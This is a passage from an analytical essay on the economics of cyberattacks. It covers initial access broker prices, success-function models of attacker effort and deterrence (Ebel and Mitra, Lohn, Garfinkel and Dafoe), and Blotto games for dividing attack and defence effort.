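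If Herley is right, defenders can cut scammers' profits by replying to their emails. In the example, the outlandish email would make no profit if 3,950 decoys, or one for every 2,500 people on the mailing list, each kept up the correspondence for as long as a typical respondent. He thought defenders had barely explored this, although hobbyists were already wasting scammers' time for fun.

### Brokers who sell the way in

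In attacks on organisations, different people often carry out the two stages. Initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access. *Money Over Morals* (2023), a study of the ransomware group Conti, describes how operators and affiliates divide the rest of the work. Operators write the ransomware and run the site where victims pay. Affiliates license the ransomware for a fee or a share of the ransom, and they usually do the slow part, which includes spreading through the victim's network, copying files and negotiating. They can break in themselves or buy access from a broker.

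Buying access removes half of the affiliate's uncertainty about whether a target is viable, because somebody has already broken in. The affiliate can also compare the access on offer before committing time to a target. Some brokers send carefully researched emails to key employees, so their stage isn't always a mass attack. But a broker who scans the internet for a common flaw can collect whatever access turns up and let customers sort through it.

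Access to ordinary people's accounts is cheap. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected prices from Genesis Market, which sold access to the online accounts of people whose computers were infected with password-stealing malware. The median price was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. At a second market, which sold compromised accounts, the median was $7, about the cost of an hour of Klara's minimum-wage work.

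Access to a company costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Cyberint's *Initial Access Brokers Report* puts most listings in 2024 at $500 to $3,000, with a few above $10,000. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*, the security company Rapid7 found an average price of just over $2,700 on three criminal forums in the second half of 2024, with 39% of listings between $500 and $1,000. SANS, a security training organisation, gives an average of about $671 for 2025.

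Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) gives an average asking price of $113,275 for the second half of 2025, about 40 times the figure from its first count, reported a year earlier. Most of that increase probably doesn't reflect what a typical buyer faces. Rapid7 had added two forums to its sample, and one of them, DarkForums, had far higher prices than the rest. On the other, RAMP, the average was almost $6,400, and two sellers had posted 79% of the listings. Buyers may also pay less than the asking price or not buy at all.

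Brokers use the victim's revenue to justify what they charge, as the attacker in the T/d model would use any visible sign of value. Revenue isn't a very reliable sign, because brokers look it up themselves and can get it wrong. Prices also didn't track claimed revenue on two forums in Rapid7's data. On one, average claimed revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year while the average price rose sixfold. On the other, revenue rose slightly and prices halved. Buyers also care how much work remains. About a third of the listings that stated a level of access offered a domain administrator's account, which controls much of a company's network. Ordinary user accounts on a single machine, which give a buyer the least to work with, had disappeared from the sample.

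Even several thousand dollars for access is a small part of what an extortion attempt costs. If access costs $2,700, the work afterwards costs $20,000, and a victim who pays gives $500,000, the affiliate needs one payment from every 22 companies he attacks to break even. If access were free, he would still need one from every 25. Because his own work is the larger expense, he has good reason to choose his victims carefully.

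Payments to brokers and ransomware groups fit this picture only loosely. BeInCrypto reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, that brokers received at least $14 million in 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *On-Chain Ransomware Payments Dip Slightly but Remain Relatively Stable* puts the company's figure for ransomware at more than $820 million. Brokers received about $1 for every $59 that went to ransomware groups. Chainalysis can count only the payments it traces, and many affiliates break in without a broker, so the ratio is a poor guide to the price of access in any one attack.

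Public listings may also be a shrinking part of the market. ZeroFox, another security company, saw fewer of them in early 2026 than a year earlier, but thinks the trade has matured rather than declined. If the better brokers now sell privately to regular customers, forum prices will mostly reflect what the other brokers sell.

### When there is nothing to search for

Selection is difficult only when d is smaller than T. When d is at least T, the required ratio is one or less, so the attacker can attack everyone on his list, without looking for signs, and still succeed often enough.

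The value of d depends on the list of potential victims. Holders of a secret worth $100 million to a thief are extremely rare among the world's internet users, but they make up the whole of a list of ten companies known to have such secrets. If attacking each company costs $5 million, the thief needs one success in 20 to break even. If one attack in ten succeeds, he can attack all ten companies for $50 million and expect to steal one secret worth $100 million.

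Selection therefore stops being a constraint when the valuable targets are both few and publicly known. If value is concentrated but not visible, the attacker still has to find out who has it. A country's hospitals are easy to look up, but there are too many for a small group to work on each, so it still has to guess which ones would pay.

Not everyone on a public list is a viable target, as the *Forbes* example shows. The secret may be too well protected, or impossible to sell. But an attacker with only ten candidates can study each of them for months, which would be impossible with a million. A careless company on a list of ten also can't free-ride by relying on the other nine to make the attack unprofitable. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* explicitly leaves out attackers who pursue a single victim, along with advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that stay after a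 chosen target for a long time. For these attackers, the effort of finding a victim hardly matters, and the victim's value limits how much work is worthwhile.

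## When one target justifies a dedicated team

An attacker who has picked a target still has to decide how much effort to put into it. Each extra month of work usually raises the chance of getting in by less than the one before, so even a very valuable target justifies only a limited amount of effort. Economists find that limit using a success function, which gives the probability of success for each level of effort.

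### Many independent attempts

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, start from a simple case. An attacker makes y attempts to break in. Each has the same chance s of working, whatever happened in the others, and he needs only one to work. All of them fail with probability (1 − s)^y, so his chance of success is

P(y) = 1 − (1 − s)^y = 1 − exp(−λy)

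Here λ = −ln(1 − s) is the success rate per unit of effort. A harder target has a lower λ. When s is small, λ and s are nearly equal (an s of 2% gives a λ of 0.0202). In the exponential form, y can measure effort in units other than attempts, such as person-months of work.

Ebel and Mitra simplified the model from a version by Danskin, who wrote that it first came up at RAND, an American defence think tank, around 1951. In the RAND version, each attempt was a weapon sent against a defended target, and the target survived only if no weapon got through.

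A constant λ implies that an attacker's chance of getting in next month doesn't depend on how long he has been trying. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, found this pattern in data from intrusion experiments, but only during the "standard attack phase". They expected few successes while attackers were still learning about a system and in a later "innovative" phase. The exponential curve is therefore most believable for the middle of a long attack.

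### How much effort a target attracts

Let V be the extractable value and c the cost of a unit of effort. The attacker's expected profit is

V × (1 − exp(−λy)) − cy

A little more effort adds λV × exp(−λy) to his expected gain for each unit, and this falls as y grows. He should stop when it equals c, which gives a best effort of

y* = ln(V/B) / λ, where B = c/λ

B is the break-even value. If V is at or below B, even the first unit of effort costs more than it brings in, so the attacker should not attack the target. If V is above B, the attacker's chance of success at the most profitable level of effort is 1 − B/V.

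As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a person-month costs $25,000 and λ is 0.02 per person-month. The break-even value is then $1.25 million.

| Value of the target | Best effort (person-months) | Cost of effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2 million | 24 | $0.6 million | 37.5% |
| $10 million | 104 | $2.6 million | 87.5% |
| $100 million | 219 | $5.5 million | 98.8% |
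| $1 billion | 334 | $8.4 million | 99.9% |

A team of 20 would spend about five months on the $10 million target and eleven on the $100 million one. Effort only about doubles for a prize ten times as large because the attacker is already likely to succeed. After 104 person-months he has a 12.5% chance of failing, so further work can add little to his chance of success.

The results are much more sensitive to λ, which outsiders don't know and the attackers may not know either. If λ were 0.002, the break-even value would be $12.5 million. An attacker would then put no effort into the $10 million target and 1,040 person-months into the $100 million one.

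### The fixed cost of a team

A dedicated team also has a fixed cost, F, which the attacker pays before the first attempt. He has to recruit people, buy or write tools and study the target. F doesn't affect y*, because the money is gone by the time the work begins, but it does affect whether he should begin. His expected profit at the best effort has to cover it:

V − B − B × ln(V/B) ≥ F

With the fixed cost F at $3 million and the other numbers unchanged, the minimum value of a target worth attacking rises from $1.25 million to about $6.3 million. The attacker spends 81 person-months on a target just above that threshold and succeeds with a probability of 80%, but spends no effort on a target just below it. Without the fixed cost, effort would rise gradually from zero as the target's value passed B.

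A target worth between $1.25 million and $6.3 million is thus worth attacking for someone who already has a team with no more profitable work, but not for someone who would have to build one. The threshold also falls if the same tools work on several targets, because F is then spread across them.

### When better security attracts more effort

Making a target harder to break into can lead a rational attacker to work on it for longer. A lower λ makes each month of work less productive, which is a reason to do less. But it also raises his chance of failure at any given effort, so extra work has more risk of failure to reduce. For valuable targets, the second effect is stronger.

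To see where this changes, write the best effort as y* = ln(λV/c) / λ. As λ falls, y* rises for as long as ln(V/B) is greater than 1, or V is more than about 2.7 times B. (The exact multiple is e, the base of natural logarithms.) Once hardening has raised B above V/2.7, more of it reduces effort. Here is the $10 million target again at different levels of security:

| λ | Break-even value | Best effort (person-months) | Chance of success | Attacker's expected profit |
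|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | $0.6 million | 69 | 94% | $7.6 million |
| 0.02 | $1.25 million | 104 | 87.5% | $6.2 million |
| 0.01 | $2.5 million | 139 | 75% | $4.0 million |
| 0.0068 | $3.7 million | 147 | 63% | $2.6 million |
| 0.005 | $5 million | 139 | 50% | $1.5 million |
| 0.003 | $8.3 million | 61 | 17% | $0.1 million |
| 0.0025 | $10 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's spending peaks at 1/e of the target's value, or about 37%. His chance of success and his profit fall with each improvement in the target's security, even when he responds by working harder. A company that improves its security and then sees more determined attacks may therefore be doing the right thing. Ebel and Mitra compare the pattern to an arms race in which one side keeps up for a while, then cuts back and finally drops out.

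The fixed cost makes the attacker give up sooner. If he needs a $3 million team, he quits once λ falls below about 0.0075, because the expected profit no longer covers the team. As λ falls, his effort climbs to nearly 150 person-months, then drops to zero at that threshold. Starting from a λ of 0.02, the defender has to make the target 2.7 times as hard to break into to deter him, compared with eight times without the fixed cost.

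### Paying for deterrence

Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that zero the price of deterrence, and they ask when a defender should pay it. In one of their examples, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 10 if an attack succeeds, and each unit of effort costs either side 1. An attack on the undefended system succeeds 75% of the time, and z units of defence reduce this to 75%/(z + 1). Their equations give the following results.

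| Spending on defence | Chance that an attempt works | Attacker's effort | Chance of a breach | Defender's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.7 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.2 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 6.9 | 9.5% | 0 | 0 | 6.9 |

The defender does best by spending 6.9, which deters the attack altogether. Spending 1.7 would be optimal under an influential model by Gordon and Loeb, which doesn't include an attacker who adjusts his effort. Under that model, a defender should never spend more than 37% of the expected loss. In this example, spending 1.7 leaves the defender close to the point where the attacker works hardest. Ebel and Mitra conclude that the model's optimal spending is generally too low.

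A defender may do better to invest partially in security, or not at all, than to spend enough to deter an attack. A small difference in a system's initial vulnerability can change which option is best, so two similar companies might sensibly spend very different amounts. The case for full deterrence is strongest when the defender's loss is large compared with the attacker's gain.

It also depends on estimating the attacker's gain correctly. Suppose in the same example the attack is worth 20 to the attacker, but the defender thinks it is worth 10 and still spends 6.9. The attacker now puts in about seven units of effort and succeeds half the time. The defender's total cost is 11.9, compared with 9.6 for no defence at all. Ebel and Mitra point out that either side could gain from spreading false estimates of what is at stake.

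### Attackers who can stop

In these calculations the attacker fixes y in advance, which makes sense for weapons launched together. A hacking team can stop as soon as it gets in and save the rest of its budget, which changes the answer considerably. If λ is constant, the team learns nothing from failure, so after 100 months without success it faces the same choice as on the first day. If V is greater than B, it should keep going until it succeeds, at an average cost of B.

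The $10 million target then takes an average of 50 person-months and yields an expected profit of $8.75 million, instead of $6.15 million. The break-even value stays the same, but a $3 million team now pays for itself on any target worth more than $4.25 million. Hardening raises the average effort, 1/λ, up to the point where the attacker gives up.

Real teams do abandon targets, which may happen because their funding ends, the thing they want loses its value, or months of failure convince them that λ is lower than they thought. The best effort y* is a reasonable guide for an attacker who has to commit a budget in advance, but it probably understates how long an attacker will persist if they can renew the budget every month.

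### When the defender's effort enters the contest

The exponential model brings in the defender only through λ. Economists who study contests often compare the two sides' efforts directly:

P(x) = x / (x + D)

where x is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's, in the same units. This is the simplest version of the ratio form that Hirshleifer (1989) discusses in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, along with its uses in wars, lawsuits and elections. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* (2022) applies a version of it to cyberattacks. For mobile phishing, the paper instead multiplies the share of people whom the attacker can fool by the chance that the defender misses the malware.

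With the ratio form, the best effort is

x* = √(VD/c) − D

and the break-even value is cD. Effort now grows roughly with the square root of value, much faster than the logarithm in the exponential model. If D is 50 person-months, the break-even value is again $1.25 million, which allows a direct comparison.

| Value of the target | Exponential: effort and chance of success | Ratio: effort and chance of success |
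|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 104 person-months, 87.5% | 91 person-months, 65% |
| $100 million | 219 person-months, 98.8% | 397 person-months, 89% |
| $1 billion | 334 person-months, 99.9% | 1,364 person-months, 96% |

The two functions give fairly similar team sizes for the $10 million target but differ by a factor of four for the billion-dollar one. In the ratio form, an attacker who outspends the defender ten to one still fails one time in 11, so adding people remains profitable if the prize is large enough. Predictions of team size from the value of an extreme target therefore depend mostly on which function is used, and both functions come from assumptions about contests rather than from measured break-ins.

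Under the ratio form, hardening also raises the attacker's effort at first if V is more than four times the break-even value. The attacker's effort peaks when the two sides spend the same amount and the attacker succeeds half the time. A $3 million fixed cost again raises the threshold, to about $8.1 million.

Hirshleifer's general version raises both efforts to a power m. If m is above 1, early effort brings increasing returns, which has much the same effect as a fixed cost. When m is 2, the threshold in the example doubles to $2.5 million, and at that point the attacker's effort jumps from zero to 50 person-months.

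He also objects that, under the ratio form, anyone who spends nothing on defence loses everything to an opponent who spends almost nothing. He proposes a curve based on the difference between the two efforts, 1 / (1 + exp(k(D − x))), where k sets how much the difference matters. This allows a side to surrender and keep something, as countries sometimes do. The curve works less well for break-ins because it gives an attacker who does nothing a chance of success, which is 12% when k is 0.04 and D is 50.

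### One team that learns

The success rate λ depends on how the target's defences combine. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target with n separate defences, each of which fails against a given attempt with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if all of them fail, which happens with probability pⁿ if they are independent. With five defences that each fail 5% of the time, an attacker making independent attempts needs an average of 3.2 million tries. A sixth such defence would raise this to 64 million.

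Worms and botnets can easily make millions of attempts, but they repeat one technique, so a defence that stops one attempt usually stops them all. Lohn considers what happens if AI makes each attempt different.

He also considers an attacker who learns. Once this attacker has beaten a defence, he can beat it again, so he can work through the five one at a time. Each takes an average of 19 failures, and the total is

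n × (1 − p) / p = 95 failures

If each try costs $1,000 and the attacker can stop once he is in, getting past five defences costs an average of $3.2 billion with independent attempts, but only $100,000 with learning (95 failures and five successes). With learning, a sixth defence adds an average of only 19 more failures. An attacker who learns can therefore make a large profit from a $10 million target that would be hopeless with independent attempts. This is the best argument for a dedicated team in any of these models, because a team that stays with one target can remember what worked.

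Unequal defences are better for the defender than equal ones with the same average failure rate. If two defences each fail 2% of the time, a learner makes 98 failed attempts on average before getting past both. If one fails 1% of the time and the other 3%, the average rises to 131.

### The chance of detection

The attacker needs time inside or around the target to learn about it, and the defender may notice. Suppose each failed try has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, after which the defender throws him out and repairs everything. Lohn calculates that a campaign with 95 failures has a 0.95⁹⁵ chance of going unnoticed, which is under 1%. If the attacker can start again 100 times, Lohn's formula gives about a 54% chance that at least one campaign succeeds.

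Both figures are too low, because the formula uses the average number of failures for every campaign. Some campaigns succeed after fewer failures, and those are the most likely to go unnoticed. Against a single defence, the attacker has a 5% chance on each try of beating it and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed (95% × 5%). Otherwise, he tries again with the same odds. His probability of beating the defence before being noticed is therefore 5 / (5 + 4.75), or 51%. His probability of beating five in a row is 3.5%, and over 100 campaigns his chance of succeeding at least once is 97%.

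The correction matters even more in Lohn's larger example, which has 100,000 attackers. He calculates that, without the correction, 15 such defences would keep the chance of any breach below 5%. Allowing for lucky campaigns raises that chance to about 99%, and the defender would need 22 defences to get it below 5%.

His broader point still holds. Adding a few defences can offset a large increase in the number of attackers, because each one roughly halves the chance of an unnoticed campaign. Without detection, a sixth defence adds little work for an attacker who learns. Learning still helps the attacker when there is detection. With five defences, he needs an average of 28 campaigns and about 570 tries, compared with 3.2 million if each try were independent. At $1,000 a try, that is $570,000. If each return also costs him $50,000 for new equipment and false identities, the total rises to about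 $2 million, so the defender gains a lot from making it expensive to come back.

Lohn also measures detection in time. If noticing an intruder takes as long on average as breaking one defence, the intruder gets past each defence unnoticed 37% of the time and past ten about 0.005% of the time. Speeding up both sides equally doesn't change these chances but lets attackers run more campaigns. To offset a million-fold speed-up, the defender needs about 14 more defences. Lohn considers such increases small, but few organisations could find 14 more defences that work independently of their existing ones, and he concedes that each may get in the way of ordinary work. He is more convincing on the limits to speed. Attackers have to wait for someone to open a phishing email and often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow transfers or require a person to approve risky actions.

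### Shared weaknesses, insiders and repairs

Real defences often fail together. Two products may rely on the same login system, or a single administrator may be able to switch both off. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) accounts for this with a factor f, which multiplies the chance that a defence fails when the one before it has failed. If f is 10, a defence that normally fails 5% of the time fails 50% of the time after another has failed. One attempt in 320 then gets through five such defences, compared with one in 3.2 million if they failed independently.

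Lohn replies that attackers resemble one another too. If one has failed, others with the same tools and training will probably fail as well, and he finds that this similarity helps the defender much more than similar defences hurt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his factor for similar attackers multiplies a chance of failure that is already close to 100%, so a tiny change in the factor has a large effect on the chance of success. In the example with one success in 320, a factor of 1.002 cuts the chance that each later attempt succeeds by nearly two-thirds. His reply is also weaker for a dedicated team, which learns from its failures and changes its approach.

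If an insider's access gets the attacker past three of the five defences, only two remain. Beating both then takes 400 independent attempts, instead of 3.2 million for all five, and a learner has a 26% chance of doing it unnoticed. In the single-target model, an insider who raises λ from 0.02 to 0.1 increases the expected profit from the $10 million target by about $2.7 million, which is the most the attacker should offer as a bribe.

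Defenders can account for insiders by counting only the defences that one insider can't bypass alone. For example, if two people must approve a large transfer, the attacker has to recruit a second insider or deceive someone. Recruiting also risks detection, since the employee may report the offer. Insiders may still be common and harmful, but the model remains useful if its numbers are adjusted for them.

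When a company discovers one intruder and changes a password or patches a flaw, it also shuts out any other intruders using the same password or flaw. Lohn says that his model leaves this out, so it overstates the danger from many attackers at once. The effect could be very large. If ten learners take turns at random against the five defences, and detecting any one learner resets the progress of all ten, they need about 270,000 tries in total on average, compared with 570 for one learner alone.

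That is an extreme case, because a patch closes one flaw but not the others that rival teams have found. It also gives no protection against a team working alone, since Lohn already assumes that the defender repairs everything after noticing the team. He may overestimate the defender's recovery, because a team that has lost its access still knows how the network is laid out and who works there, which should make its next campaign easier than its first.

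### When both sides spend more

Attackers and defenders often increase their efforts together, for instance when both get better tools for finding software flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that such joint increases tend to help attackers at first and defenders later.

Their cyberattack model starts with N flaws in the defender's software. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random, and the defender fixes whatever he finds. As long as neither number exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days left for the attacker is

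A × (N − D) / N

If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw out of ten, they probably find different ones, and the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. If each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

Garfinkel and Dafoe measure success by the number of zero-days, but a dedicated team may need only one. The results are less reassuring when we also consider the probability that the team has at least one.

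| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Expected zero-days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 97.8% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker's expected number of zero-days starts to fall once both sides find more than half the flaws, but the chance of having at least one stays at 90% or above until the defender finds the last flaw. Layered defences reduce this advantage, because a single zero-day may get the attacker past only one layer.

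The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. A small army can't cover a long border, so the attacker breaks through at a gap, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce it:

- A fully defended point yields the attacker almost nothing.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, there are gaps to exploit.
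- The attacker succeeds overall if he succeeds at one point, and fails if he fails at all of them.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles produce two hits on average and 100 produce 20. Firing more on both sides helps only the attacker, because too many interceptors would get in each other's way.

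Whether software meets the condition depends on how quickly programmers add new flaws. The model assumes a single round in which they add none. In practice, defenders would have to find most of the existing flaws and keep ahead of the new ones. Automated tools might also help defenders by leading both sides to the same flaws. An attacker who finds only flaws that the defender has already fixed gets no zero-days, however many others remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other ways of tricking people for later work, and those seem harder for a defender to cover fully.

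## How effort is divided among several targets

The attacker in the last section had one target and could buy as much effort as he liked. Most attackers have several possible targets and too few skilled people to work on all of them, so time spent on one target is unavailable for the others. The best way to divide that time depends mostly on whether a second success is worth anything after the first, and on how defenders react.

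### A fixed budget

Suppose the attacker has a fixed number of person-months and spends yᵢ of them on target i. With the exponential success function, his expected gain is the sum of Vᵢ × (1 − exp(−λᵢyᵢ)) over all the targets, and one more month on target i adds about λᵢVᵢ × exp(−λᵢyᵢ). If a month added more on one target than on another, he could do better by moving a month across. At the best division, no such move is left:

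λᵢVᵢ × exp(−λᵢyᵢ) = m for every target he attacks

λᵢVᵢ ≤ m for every target he leaves alone

An attacker's last month of work brings in the same amount, m, on every target he attacks. He spends no time on a target whose first month would bring in less than m.

Suppose an attacker has a budget of 100 person-months, λ is 0.02 for every target, and the targets are worth $100 million, $50 million and $5 million. The attacker gains the most by spending 67 months on the first, 33 on the second and none on the third. The last month on each of the first two adds about $520,000, while the first month on the third would add only $100,000.

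| Division of 100 person-months | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 67, 33 and 0 | $98 million |
| 50, 50 and 0 | $95 million |
| All on the $100 million target | $86 million |
| A third on each | $75 million |

The 67 and 33 are roughly proportional to the targets' values only by coincidence. With 200 person-months, the attacker would spend 117 on the first target and 83 on the second. The gap stays at about 35 person-months because it takes that much effort for returns on the first target to fall to the second's starting level. He spends nothing on the $5 million target until his budget reaches about 265 person-months.

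If the attacker could easily buy more effort at $25,000 per person-month, that target would be well worth attacking, because its break-even value would be $1.25 million. But the attacker's effort is limited, and each person-month can earn $520,000 elsewhere, which raises the effective break-even value to m/λ, or $26 million. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* derives the same rule for a general class of success functions. It defines the shadow price of the attacker's limit as what a unit of effort earns minus what it costs. Here that is $495,000, so the attacker would pay a great deal for one more skilled person.

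Whether a target gets any effort depends on more than its value. A fourth target worth $200 million with a λ of 0.002 would get none, because the first month of effort on it would add only $400,000.

The choice of success function matters less here than it did for a single target, at least with a small budget. If each defender has put in 50 person-months and the ratio form applies, the best division of 100 months is again 67, 33 and 0. With 400 months, the best division is 195, 160 and 45 under the exponential form, but 235, 151 and 14 under the ratio form.

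### Reasons to concentrate

The rule assumes that work on a target raises the attacker's chance of getting in from the first day. If he instead needs 20 person-months to learn each target before he has any chance, he can expect $72 million from working on both large targets and $80 million from working on the largest alone. A fixed amount of preparation for each target therefore leads him to work on fewer targets.

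It also assumes that he fixes the division in advance. An attacker who can move on as soon as he succeeds should start with the $100 million target, stay until he gets in, and then turn to the next. This raises his expected gain from $98 million to $118 million, because he spends no months on a target he has already robbed. He has a 59% chance of reaching even the $5 million target. The 67–33 split suits attackers who must strike several targets together, perhaps because the first theft would put the others on guard.

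### When only the first success pays

In the cases discussed so far, robbing one target leaves the others as valuable as before. Targets are substitutes when their assets are so similar that a successful attack on one removes most of the reason to attack the rest. For example, two companies might hold copies of the same formula.

Take the extreme case in which a second success is worth nothing. The attacker then cares only about his chance of succeeding at least once, which for two targets is

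1 − exp(−(λ₁y₁ + λ₂y₂))

Moving a month from the harder target to the easier one always increases the sum in the inner brackets, so the attacker should spend all his time on the easier one. With 100 person-months and λs of 0.02 and 0.03, he has a 95% chance of success if he works only on the easier target, 92% if he splits his time equally, and 86% if he works only on the harder one. If both companies had the same λ, he could divide his time in any way without changing his chances.

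The harder target seems completely safe, although it is only 50% harder to break into, but this can change if a second success is worth even a little to the attacker. An attacker with a 95% chance of robbing the easier target gains very little from his last few months there. If a second success is worth even 3% of the first, he should shift some effort to the harder target. At 10%, he should spend about a third of his time on the harder target. Attackers with less time have more reason to concentrate on one target. With a budget of 20 person-months, an attacker should split his effort only if a second success is worth at least about 61% of the first.

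Even when two targets are perfect substitutes, an attacker may work on both if he doesn't know which is easier. Suppose that each target has a λ of either 0.05 or 0.005, with equal odds. Spending all 100 months on one target succeeds 69% of the time, while spending 50 on each succeeds 81% of the time, because he is likely to fail only if both are hard. Splitting still succeeds 79% of the time if the second target is a quarter harder, whichever λ it has. He can also switch targets as he learns. After 50 months of failure on one target, the chance that it is an easy one falls from 50% to about 10%, and a sensible attacker would have moved on well before then.

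The other reason to spread effort is that returns can diminish within a target. λ is constant in the exponential model, but a real team probably tries the most promising routes first, so its λ falls over time. One way to model this is to replace λy with a term proportional to the square root of y, scaled so that 100 months on either target gives the same chance of success as before. The best division of 100 months is then 69 on the easier target and 31 on the harder one, which gives a 97% chance of at least one success.

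### Costs shared between targets

Sometimes the same work gives an attacker access to several targets, as when the extortion group Clop exploited a flaw in a file-transfer program. The cost of attacking N targets is then C₀ + aN, as in a mixed attack, even when N is very small.

Suppose a tool costs an attacker $6 million to develop and another $500,000 to adapt to each target. It works one time in five, and each target holds a different secret worth $10 million to him. His expected gain per target is $2 million, so he would expect to lose $4.5 million if he used the tool on only one target, break even at four, and make $9 million at ten. Going from five targets to ten raises his costs by only 29%, so the attack is partly scalable. No single company would justify developing the tool, so a company that considers only its own value to an attacker will underestimate the danger.

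If the ten secrets are copies of one another, most of this advantage disappears. If the attacker targets all ten at once, he has an 89% chance of getting the secret but loses about $2 million. If he instead attacks them one at a time and stops when he succeeds, he makes about $0.7 million.

These figures assume that the ten attempts are independent, which is unlikely when they all use one tool. Lohn observes that large-scale attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, and a tool may behave the same way across targets with the same software. If it works everywhere or nowhere, the attacker can try it on one company and adapt it for the other nine only if it works. If each company holds a different secret, this raises his expected profit from $9 million to $12.6 million. If they all hold the same secret, attempts after the first can't help him, and the tool isn't worth building.

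A shared supplier can be a more attractive target than any of its customers. The three targets in the earlier example are worth $155 million in total. If one supplier has access to all of them and is only as secure as they are, an attacker who spends his 100 months on the supplier can expect to gain $134 million, compared with $98 million from attacking the customers directly. If the supplier is twice as hard to break into as any of them (λ = 0.01), he does as well by attacking it as by attacking the customers.

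### One defender with several targets

Defenders also have limited budgets, and an attacker's best division of effort changes when defenders shift theirs. *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game* assumes one attacker and one defender, who agree on what each target is worth and choose at the same time how to divide their effort. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

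In the simplest version, each side picks targets with certain probabilities. Suppose the defender can watch one target at a time and stops any attack on it, and ignore the costs of attacking and watching. For the same three targets, the equilibrium is:

| Target | Chance that the defender watches it | Chance that the attacker picks it |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 67% | 33% |
| $50 million | 33% | 67% |
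| $5 million | 0 | 0 |

Of the two main targets, the attacker picks the one worth $50 million twice as often as the one worth $100 million. This is because the defender watches the $100 million target so often that an attack on either one brings in $33 million on average. If the attacker favoured the larger target, the defender would watch it all the time. A record of past attacks could therefore make the $50 million target look like the one attackers want most.

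When each side can choose how much effort to put into a target, the division of effort depends on the success function. The paper's product form multiplies the attacker's efficiency by the defender's inefficiency. In this form, the defender always puts more effort into more valuable targets, but the attacker may put in more, the same amount or less. The attacker avoids the more valuable targets if each extra unit of defence cuts a growing share of the remaining risk. In the ratio form, both sides put some effort into every target and more into the valuable ones. In one example where both run short of resources, they divide their budgets in proportion to the targets' value, so the attacker's 100 months split into 65, 32 and 3.

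The $5 million target, which got nothing before, now gets three months of effort because the defender has left it almost unguarded. The cut-off in the fixed-budget rule therefore depends on small targets having some protection of their own.

A larger budget can also leave the attacker worse off. If the defender has money to spare, he answers each increase in attack effort with more defence, and the attacker can spend more for a smaller profit. The paper suggests that the attacker would do better to look for new targets than to put everything into fighting a well-funded defender.

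### Colonel Blotto

In the Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide fixed forces among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a field wins all of it. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the French mathematician Émile Borel first described such a game in 1921, and the name comes from a 1950 memorandum by Gross and Wagner at RAND. Solutions for unequal forces and three or more equally valuable fields came only in 2006.

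Both sides usually have to randomise. If the defender always sends the same forces to the same fields, the attacker can send slightly more to some of them and nothing to the rest.

A simplified version, the General Lotto game, lets each side exceed its budget on some occasions as long as it keeps to it on average. The side with the smaller budget then wins an average share of the total value equal to

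(smaller budget) / (2 × larger budget)

An attacker with half the defender's resources gets a quarter of the total value, however that value is spread over the fields. Paarporn and Marden consider this a good approximation to the original game when there are about ten or more fields.

They also model the case in which the attacker needs to win only one field. They have in mind the weak points of a single network, but the mathematics also fits several copies of one secret if a single defender guards them all. With n copies, the defender does as badly as if he were guarding one copy against an attacker with n times the budget. If there are five copies and the two budgets are equal, the secret stays safe 10% of the time. To keep it safe 90% of the time, the defender needs 25 times the attacker's budget, compared with five times for a single copy. The defender protects all the copies equally,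 at a level he picks at random, and the attacker puts all his effort into one copy, also picked at random.

In *Cybercrime and Prevention* (accepted by the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, 2026), Benkő, Parti and Biczók apply Blotto to social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking software. In their first model, a government defends its population against five kinds of fraud, including fake technical support, romance scams and callers who pretend to be grandchildren in trouble. The size of each battlefield comes from a 2022 survey in which 4,200 people in the United States, Hungary and Finland reported whether they had encountered each fraud in the past year. A country gets 5, 10 or 15 defensive troops depending on its cybersecurity spending, and faces up to 20 attacking troops depending on how visible, valuable, accessible and poorly protected its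 people are. A second model does the same for individual organisations.

Benkő and colleagues want prevention campaigns to match local conditions instead of global trends. A model that uses local data is a reasonable start, but it makes strong assumptions. It treats all criminals as a single adversary, counts a loss on any battlefield as equally bad, and assumes strategic skill that, as Benkő and colleagues acknowledge, real criminals may lack. The survey also records where fraudsters have been active under existing defences, but they may go elsewhere after a new campaign.

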